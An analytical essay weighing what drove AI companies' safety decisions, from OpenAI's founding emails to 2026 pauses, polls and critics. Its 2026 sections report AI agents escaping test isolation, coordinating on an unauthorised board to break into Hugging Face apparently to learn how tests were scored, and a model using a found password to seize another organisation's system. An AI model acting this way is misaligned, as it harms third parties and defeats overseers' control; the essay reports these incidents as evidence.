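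It is also unclear how much of this depended on Musk. OpenAI says that it raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. He also brought publicity and helped with recruiting, so his part was larger than his third of the money suggests. Still, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million before Musk told them to announce a billion, and they might have gone ahead on a smaller scale without him.

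Bostrom's book probably made the founding of OpenAI somewhat more likely and gave the organization much of its language about safety. The documents fall well short of showing that the book was *the* cause.

### An essay that reached the founders too late

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He asked what would happen in a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI takes a month to go from the intelligence of a cow to solving the hardest problems in mathematics. If AI improved that suddenly, giving everyone the method might let the least careful person build the first superintelligence.

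On 2 January 2016, someone sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues six minutes later. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within another 48 minutes. He summarised the argument accurately and said that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should share the benefits and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied, "Yup".

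Few essays about AI have such good evidence that they reached the people in charge. OpenAI later became more secretive. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, and in 2023 it published very little about how it had built GPT-4. But the order of these events doesn't show that the blog post caused the change.

The earlier emails undermine that account. In June 2015, Altman had already proposed an ongoing discussion about what to publish and what to withhold. In November, he planned to require board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders had reservations about openness before the essay existed, and Sutskever's reply seems to explain a policy he already held, though the essay may have made him state it more firmly. He also called openness the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", which gives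 a commercial explanation for both the early openness and the later secrecy. Once OpenAI could attract researchers without publishing everything, it had less to gain from sharing its methods with competitors.

### Two forecasts in Washington and on Wall Street

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AGI might arrive by 2027 and that the American government would end up running a project to build it. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Readers suspected a connection because the recommendation came five months after the essay and shared its central idea.

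But Altman had used the same comparison in his email nine years earlier, and it is the first one most Americans think of for a crash programme. The commission had also been worried about China long before Aschenbrenner wrote. Better evidence would be a staff memo or an early draft that borrowed something distinctive from the essay, such as one of its unusual estimates. Without that, the timing is only weak evidence. The commission can also only advise, so even proof that the essay influenced its report would leave open whether the report affected any decision.

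The link between the essay and a decision is more direct for investors. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name as his essay, and by the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Its investors plainly knew his forecast, because the fund existed to bet on it. The fund's effect on AI is less clear. Buying a chip maker's shares from another investor gives the company no new money, though heavy buying can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise capital later.

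*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, reached a more powerful reader. Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government might need to pause AI, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The evidence linking the scenario to him ends there. The administration's AI plan that July aimed to win the race and remove regulations, which is roughly the opposite of what the scenario's writers wanted. Perhaps Vance took the danger more seriously in private, but crediting *AI 2027* with a decision would require finding one that he made differently because of it.

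### How written safety policies spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability, required stronger safeguards at each one, and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that "within a few months" the other companies "all followed suit".

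The dates partly support this. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months later. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024, after eight months, and Meta's equivalent in February 2025, after seventeen. Amodei is right that other companies adopted similar policies, but Meta took much longer than "a few months."

*Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, grants that the policies have a similar structure but suggests that large laboratories facing the same regulatory pressure may have developed them in parallel. The timing makes this quite plausible. Google published its framework a few days before a summit in Seoul where sixteen companies promised governments that they would write such policies. Meta published its own a week before the next summit, in Paris, when the policies were due. Copying Anthropic would not by itself explain why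 both companies published just before those meetings.

OpenAI is the company most likely to have been influenced directly by Anthropic, since the timing of its policy is harder to explain by a summit. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that a new team would write a policy of this kind. It had time to copy the idea, but it may also have started earlier. Both companies had worked with the same outside testing group, now called METR, which had helped to develop the idea and wanted the whole industry to adopt it. Governments may also have based what they asked of other companies on Anthropic's policy. If so, Anthropic deserves some credit for the later policies too, though its influence came partly through officials.

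The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's most demanding commitment, a pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar allowance ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That order fits the theory that companies copy each other's concessions as well as their precautions, but the same competitive pressure could have led both to weaken their policies.

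In an assurance game, it makes sense to let restraint depend on what others do. But a company decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and when the leading companies are only months apart, it can nearly always say that it doesn't. Having a policy or lacking one also doesn't determine how a company acts. Anthropic postponed a model in the autumn of 2026, months after it dropped the pledge.

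### The Race to the Top

Amodei describes the spread of safety practices as part of a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes technical safety methods that others can use, and he says its detailed reports on risk help the public supervise the industry. He also says competitors adopt Anthropic's responsible practices because those practices attract good researchers. His evidence is that rivals took more interest in a practice after recruits told them it was why they chose Anthropic. He describes a similar effect among customers and the media, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

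Amodei knows firsthand that he asked recruits to pass on their reasons, so his testimony is valuable on that point. He is in a much worse position to know what happened inside the companies that received the message. They may have told him, or he may have inferred their interest from what they did next. He is also more likely to remember the practices that spread than those that everyone ignored. His company benefits from the story too, because it presents commercial success as a safety measure.

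The account would be easy to test with dated internal messages from the rejected companies, which could show whether managers discussed a practice because they had lost a recruit over it. The OpenAI emails show that companies write such things down, but also that a company can respond to losing people to a rival's principles by offering more money. When OpenAI was recruiting on the strength of its mission in December 2015, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers". OpenAI responded by raising its founding researchers' pay by $100,000 each.

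Higher pay does less to attract a recruit who cares strongly about a practice, and some practices cost less than a raise for a whole research team. So the Race to the Top probably works best for cheap, visible measures, such as publishing a policy or inviting outside testers. It should work worst for a long pause, which costs far more than losing a few recruits. The history of the safety policies fits this pattern, since the documents spread while the pledge to pause disappeared.

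*Two Anthropics* argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue. That may be true of competition for customers, but a successful company also attracts more recruits, so rivals who want to hire the same people should feel more pressure to copy it. The essay is more convincing when it says that the claim that Anthropic influences its rivals is hard to falsify. If rivals adopt a practice, Anthropic can take the credit, and if they don't, it can say that they would have behaved worse without it. A fair test would specify in advance the practice, who should adopt it, and by when.

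Hassabis is gloomier about the industry. In a conversation reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for smart regulation. He too runs one of the competitors, but if the Race to the Top were as strong as Amodei believes, the head of a rival would probably notice it and see less need for regulation.

### Warnings that draw people into building AI

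Amodei admits that although the Race to the Top works better if Anthropic is the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". This admission is more credible because it goes against his interest. It raises the problem of *sign*, which is whether a warning, or a company founded because of one, has on the whole made AI safer or more dangerous.

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent much of the previous two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone. An ambitious reader who is warned that a machine could take over the world also learns that somebody could build the most powerful machine in history.

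Altman's remark is another founder's recollection from years later, and the 2015 emails about starting OpenAI don't mention Yudkowsky. But the emails do support the general mechanism. Altman's first message moves straight from the thought that nobody can stop AI to a plan for building it. The founders were also preparing a public letter calling for regulation, but in June Altman advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way. The mission also let OpenAI hire scarce researchers for less. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founding researchers, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, according to Brockman, while OpenAI's founding team received salaries of $275,000 plus some stock. Not every recruit had such a high competing offer, though, and John Schulman's from DeepMind was only about $250,000.

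Other critics think the warnings serve the people who issue them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also write that figures such as Musk, Thiel and Altman gain attention, political power and venture capital from their alarmist claims. Their review of academic papers can't establish that, because showing why anybody invested requires evidence from investors.

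Some of their political examples are stronger than others. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of a statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety had published in May. The matching wording is nearly conclusive evidence that the statement reached her, but it doesn't show that the statement changed the law, since the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier. Bareis and colleagues also say that the ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policy. The record suggests otherwise, since Andreessen has attacked that agenda in print and Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

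The main reply to the argument about sign is that people would have built AI anyway. Google had the money and the researchers, and cheaper chips were making the work affordable for many others. Tallinn was among Anthropic's early backers and invested because he worried about AI, but well-known AI researchers have seldom had trouble raising money, and ordinary venture capitalists would probably have invested instead. On this view, the warnings changed who built AI and how carefully, but had little effect on when it was built. This is fairly convincing for Anthropic in 2021, but less so for DeepMind in 2010, when hardly any investor would listen to a plan to build AGI.

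Another reply is that worried people made AI safer from inside the companies. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams at OpenAI used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to apply the technique to human values, which required a language model capable of a real conversation, so he and other safety researchers helped to train larger and larger ones. This work produced a way to make models behave better, but also bigger models and, eventually, assistants that companies could sell.

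Suppose worried founders and researchers brought dangerous AI forward by two years, and each lost year of preparation adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Their safety work then has to reduce that chance by more than one percentage point to leave the world better off. Nobody knows either number, but the calculation shows that a safety-minded company has to make up for the preparation time its success takes away from everyone, so being more careful than its rivals isn't enough.

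Whether an idea does more good than harm may also change as it becomes familiar. In 2010, an investor could hear a talk about superintelligence and discover an opportunity he had never considered. By April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared, large technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Their investors hardly needed a scenario to learn that AI might be valuable, while many legislators had still heard very little about losing control of it.

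## Judging what letters, employees and public warnings changed at AI companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on large-scale risks, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that governments would impose if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no frontier AI company agreed to pause. Elon Musk was among the signatories, and by July he had announced a new AI company.

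In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the letter had partly succeeded or OpenAI was just in an ordinary gap between training runs. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter appeared, and a company doesn't usually start its next big training run straight away.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. Signing committed their companies to nothing, so outsiders had no promise to check. OpenAI's leaders had been more specific eight days earlier. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI could grow each year,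 with a new international body to back the agreement. OpenAI's leaders were discussing limits on the pace of AI three years before the industry's 2026 debate.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the frontier companies didn't sign, and their companies kept releasing more capable models. By the end of 2025, no open letter was known to have stopped a training run.

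### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

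OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and was supposed to keep them isolated from each other. METR, the testing group that helped develop the companies' safety policies, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

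Anthropic had a similar problem. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that reached real computer systems because a mistake had left their test environment connected to the internet. Their sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and paused the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

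### What employees asked for and what OpenAI paused

By 30 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project, which quotes the letter in *How to pace the US frontier*, takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability.

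The employee letter asking the government to slow AI down was unusual because its signatories included Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Employees usually write such letters to press their bosses to act, but this one was addressed to the government and required no change from any company. Critics complained that the industry was asking the government to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The closest thing to an official response came in September, when the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which can be useful without slowing AI development.

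On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, while it secured its research environments and expanded its monitoring of them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later. Greg Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

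On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Three days later Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Outsiders can check whether a company has released a product but not why it hasn't, and they mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own statements about the pauses in training.

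### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in. Altman said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

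Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. This looked bad, though Amodei hadn't promised to hold back a model that was nearly finished. They also report that some analysts thought no leading laboratory would slow down and risk giving rivals an advantage. OpenAI had already paused twice by then, so the analysts' claim would have been easier to defend if they had said that no laboratory would slow down by much.

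The commitment to evaluators is the easiest to check, because METR has published what it found at Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. The dates also make it doubtful that the essay caused the review. If METR began on 12 August, it started a month before Amodei published the essay, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says that Anthropic agreed to the assessment in October.

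### A delay that Anthropic announced twice

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the model's *alignment* (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

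Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one is an experiment, and safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Besides compulsory testing and evaluators, his proposed law would require companies to assess risks and would let the government block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He still thinks stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable.

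Some other measures required visible sacrifices. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving model capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees following. According to the article, Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems and paused the general release of new frontier models.

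The sceptical blog Tech Trenches is right that the delay wasn't news. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month", and NDTV reported this the next day. The decision was therefore at least five weeks old when the essay came out, and Anthropic made it before the listing. NDTV wrote in its headline that Anthropic had halted training, but if the run was due to begin in November, it hadn't started yet.

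The essay gives alignment as the reason, while the prospectus, as NDTV and Tech Trenches describe it, says Anthropic was protecting its weights from theft. Both reasons may be true, but the theft of a model would hurt Anthropic's profits as well as public safety, so the reason in the prospectus fits a commercial motive at least as well as a concern for humanity.

It would help to know when Anthropic made the decision. Wang and Soni's 29 September article about a confidential draft of the prospectus covers many risks but doesn't mention a delay, so perhaps Anthropic decided in October, after Amodei's first essay. This is only weak evidence, though, because journalists leave a lot out.

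### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after the second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

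They favour using *perplexity*, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. The number also depends on how a laboratory cuts text into pieces. Suppose two models each give a certain word a 1% chance. If the first treats the word as one piece, its perplexity on that word is 100. If the second cuts the word in two and gives each half a 10% chance, its perplexity is 10, although it predicts the word no better. Laboratories could avoid this problem by agreeing to measure prediction per character, on the same text.

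InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is a serious gap in a measure meant to detect superintelligence. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them.

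The statement is the closest a frontier company has come to the October 2025 demand, and it also leaves the final decision to society. But the 2025 signatories wanted a ban until certain conditions were met, while OpenAI plans to continue in stages and hasn't named a threshold, a date or an enforcer. On X, Altman called it a high-level idea and admitted that it was not a natural position for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

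### Three explanations for the decisions of 2026

Public and employee pressure, the agent incidents, and Anthropic's interest in a successful share sale could each explain why companies slowed down, but each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| Public and employee pressure | Companies act soon after a letter or resignation, do what people asked, and respond across the industry | No pause after the letters of 2023 and 2025; the 2026 letter was addressed to government; Google kept releasing models |
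| Agent incidents | The company responsible acts within weeks and pauses the kind of work that went wrong | OpenAI paused 29 days after tracing the July attack and within five days of the September incident |
| Anthropic's listing | Anthropic discloses costs where the law requires it, publicises its caution near the sale, and keeps selling | Delay disclosed on 26 October, new models on 9 November, listing on 19 November, essay on 30 November |

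The incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI paused the kinds of training and testing in which its agents had misbehaved, and worked on the monitoring that had failed to stop them. The employee letter is a weaker explanation. It came out between the Hugging Face attack and the August pause, so timing alone doesn't rule it out, but the employees had asked for an international effort, which OpenAI couldn't have supplied by securing its own research environments. The listing doesn't explain the pauses, because OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 before selling shares to the public, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

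Earlier warnings may still have affected how OpenAI interpreted the incidents. A manager who had never heard of AI escaping human control might have treated the attack as a badly configured test, fixed the test and carried on training. A manager who had read about that danger for ten years would be more likely to stop training and look for worse problems. This is a plausible guess, but internal messages from July could show whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

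The incidents plausibly explain why Anthropic suspended its hacking tests, but they are a poor explanation for its pretraining delay, because a model in pretraining learns from text and doesn't operate anyone's computer. Amodei also says no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. The July attack may still have contributed indirectly, by showing how well AI agents can break into a company that has something worth stealing.

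Amodei was already worried about the pace of AI before the attack. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. But that month, by Tech Trenches' account, Anthropic's pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. By late October, it had accepted a delay on its own. The attack, the employee letter and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, all happened in between. Amodei had also said publicly that the industry should slow down, and then been criticized for releasing a model ten days later. Any of these might have influenced him.

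OpenAI's pauses may have mattered as well. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount that autumn because of its safety problems. If the two companies are in an assurance game, where each is willing to slow down if the other does, hundreds of OpenAI's agents may have done more to make a delay feasible for Anthropic than the 1,100 employees who signed the letter. Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic reasoned this way, though.

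Another possibility is that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that the company finished its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started the race anyway when it launched ChatGPT about three months later. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, at a time when it had no stock listing to promote and no famous open letter to answer. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern. One reporter's impression is weak evidence. The 2022 decision is rather good evidence of what Amodei believed then, because it was expensive, but it's less informative about Anthropic now that the company is worth around a trillion dollars.

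### What the listing can explain

Tech Trenches observes that every warning from Anthropic in 2026 came out close to a product launch or a financing event. *When AI builds itself*, for example, appeared three days after the company confidentially filed for its listing in June. This timing is weak evidence against the company, because such events were frequent. Tech Trenches lists four from September to November: a launch on 22 September, the prospectus on 26 October, more launches on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. Of the 91 days in those months, 70 were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so a warning published on a random day that autumn would have had a 77% chance of being as close to one as the second essay was.

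Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. Nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Amodei, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track the indexes to buy it.

The listing does explain why the public learned of the delay when and where it did. A company selling shares has to disclose facts that could hurt investors, and it can get into legal trouble for false statements. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But the duty to disclose the delay doesn't explain why it happened, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to avoid it. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and the company warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.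 The loss would come later, since a model that begins pretraining in January can't bring in revenue in November.

The prospectus also makes it harder to separate commercial interest from public pressure. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with *any* company's AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also expects people might sue over harm done by its models. An executive who delays a model for fear of strict laws is protecting profits, but those profits are in danger only because voters would be angry. Public opinion could therefore restrain a company even if nobody there had read an open letter.

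### Critics who want more

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate what Anthropic's measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in its model the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Much of the relevant work continued during the delay, and the delayed run can use whatever Anthropic's researchers learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

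The waiting periods do better. The model's milestones are AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. They assume that a developer keeps to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, they also make the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland wants much more than these waits, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate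 a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. He judged the company's prospectus more harshly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluding that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would pace the frontier only if the whole industry did, and that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Anthropic's plan depends on the process that Amodei wants Congress to slow down. This is consistent if Amodei wants it to continue under a speed limit that applies to everyone, but it means Anthropic's own restraint could be brief.

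### Critics who don't believe it

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see pretraining begin. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. OpenAI's supposed restraint in April 2023 raised the same question. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but it doesn't rule out a generous description of a gap that was coming anyway.

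The 14-day wait has a similar weakness. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that the essay includes no promise to log which projects used the new model. Evaluators with an employee's access could solve both problems fairly easily by reading the planning documents and computer logs, then publishing a yes or no without revealing trade secrets. If Anthropic means what it says about embedded evaluators, it could ask them to do this in January.

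### Critics who think it goes too far

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams let the leading companies keep everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about controlling AI, never mentions controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear for *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself.

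The economics behind this worry is sound. Suppose obeying the law costs $50 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend a tenth of it on compliance, while Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in a single quarter. Two state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that this spares them the costs. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small firms would be exempt until they became good enough to compete.

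A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and critics took it as proof of regulatory capture. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and federal rules would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then promised to revise the provision on state laws. The draft is good evidence that Anthropic sought weaker rules in private than Amodei proposed in public six weeks later. But it does little to show that Anthropic planned to crush small rivals, because a company with that plan would want heavy rules. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge of capture, according to UA.News, because real capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public.

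Other critics fear that the United States will lose ground to China, or that cautious companies will lose ground to Google. Freedom Bunker says Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. By Amodei's figures, a six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. But if Lifland's model is roughly right, the delay would hold back the most powerful systems by only a few days, so it can't give China much of an advantage in reaching them.

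By contrast, if the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days really did postpone the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, it would use up most of a six-month lead over China, unless China waited too or the United States slowed China down another way. Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips, while Lifland proposes negotiation.

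## Judging what voters and public opinion changed in AI policy

Anthropic's warning to investors about a public backlash assumes that angry voters can get laws passed. For their anger to affect frontier AI, people have to dislike how companies are building it and care enough for that to influence their votes. Politicians then have to pass a law that applies to the companies training the most capable models. Most Americans were uneasy about AI in 2026, and in November voters in dozens of towns turned against data centres. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

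### What Americans think about the pace of AI

Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Depending on the poll, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop, but the pollsters asked rather different questions.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Question, shortened | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
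|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Should they stop or slow down until their safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | Unpublished | Unpublished |
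| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance can't explain a 22-point gap. Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what companies should do, about a week apart. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both restrictive answers, which makes stopping sound temporary and reasonable. In its poll, 30% chose to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. News may account for some of the difference, since OpenAI paused work on its most capable models while Quinnipiac was interviewing.

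YouGov got 71% in one of its two polls and 55% in the other. Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly without wanting American companies to slow down, perhaps because they expect China to carry on. Republicans seem especially likely to hold this view, as 59% said AI was advancing too quickly but only 41% wanted companies to slow down or stop. The safest reading is that most Americans are uneasy, a smaller majority wants a slower pace, and a minority wants a halt. None of the five questions mentioned a tradeoff, such as losing a lead over China or waiting longer for a medical treatment, so the polls are weak evidence of how firmly people would hold these views in a real dispute over a law.

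### How much AI weighed in the vote

*Salience* is how much an issue weighs in people's votes and attention, not what they think about it. Estimates of AI's salience in the November midterms differ widely. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But in an October NBC poll, only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges.

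Both figures can be right, because the exit poll let people rate each issue separately, while the October poll made them choose one. *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten voters also called the cost of living crucial or a major factor. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) instead asked 3,000 midterm voters for their top five issues. The cost of living came first with 60%, followed by jobs, healthcare, Social Security, corruption and immigration. AI isn't among the leading issues it lists. The categories overlap, though, because many people dislike data centres for raising their electricity bills, and a pollster might count that concern under the cost of living.

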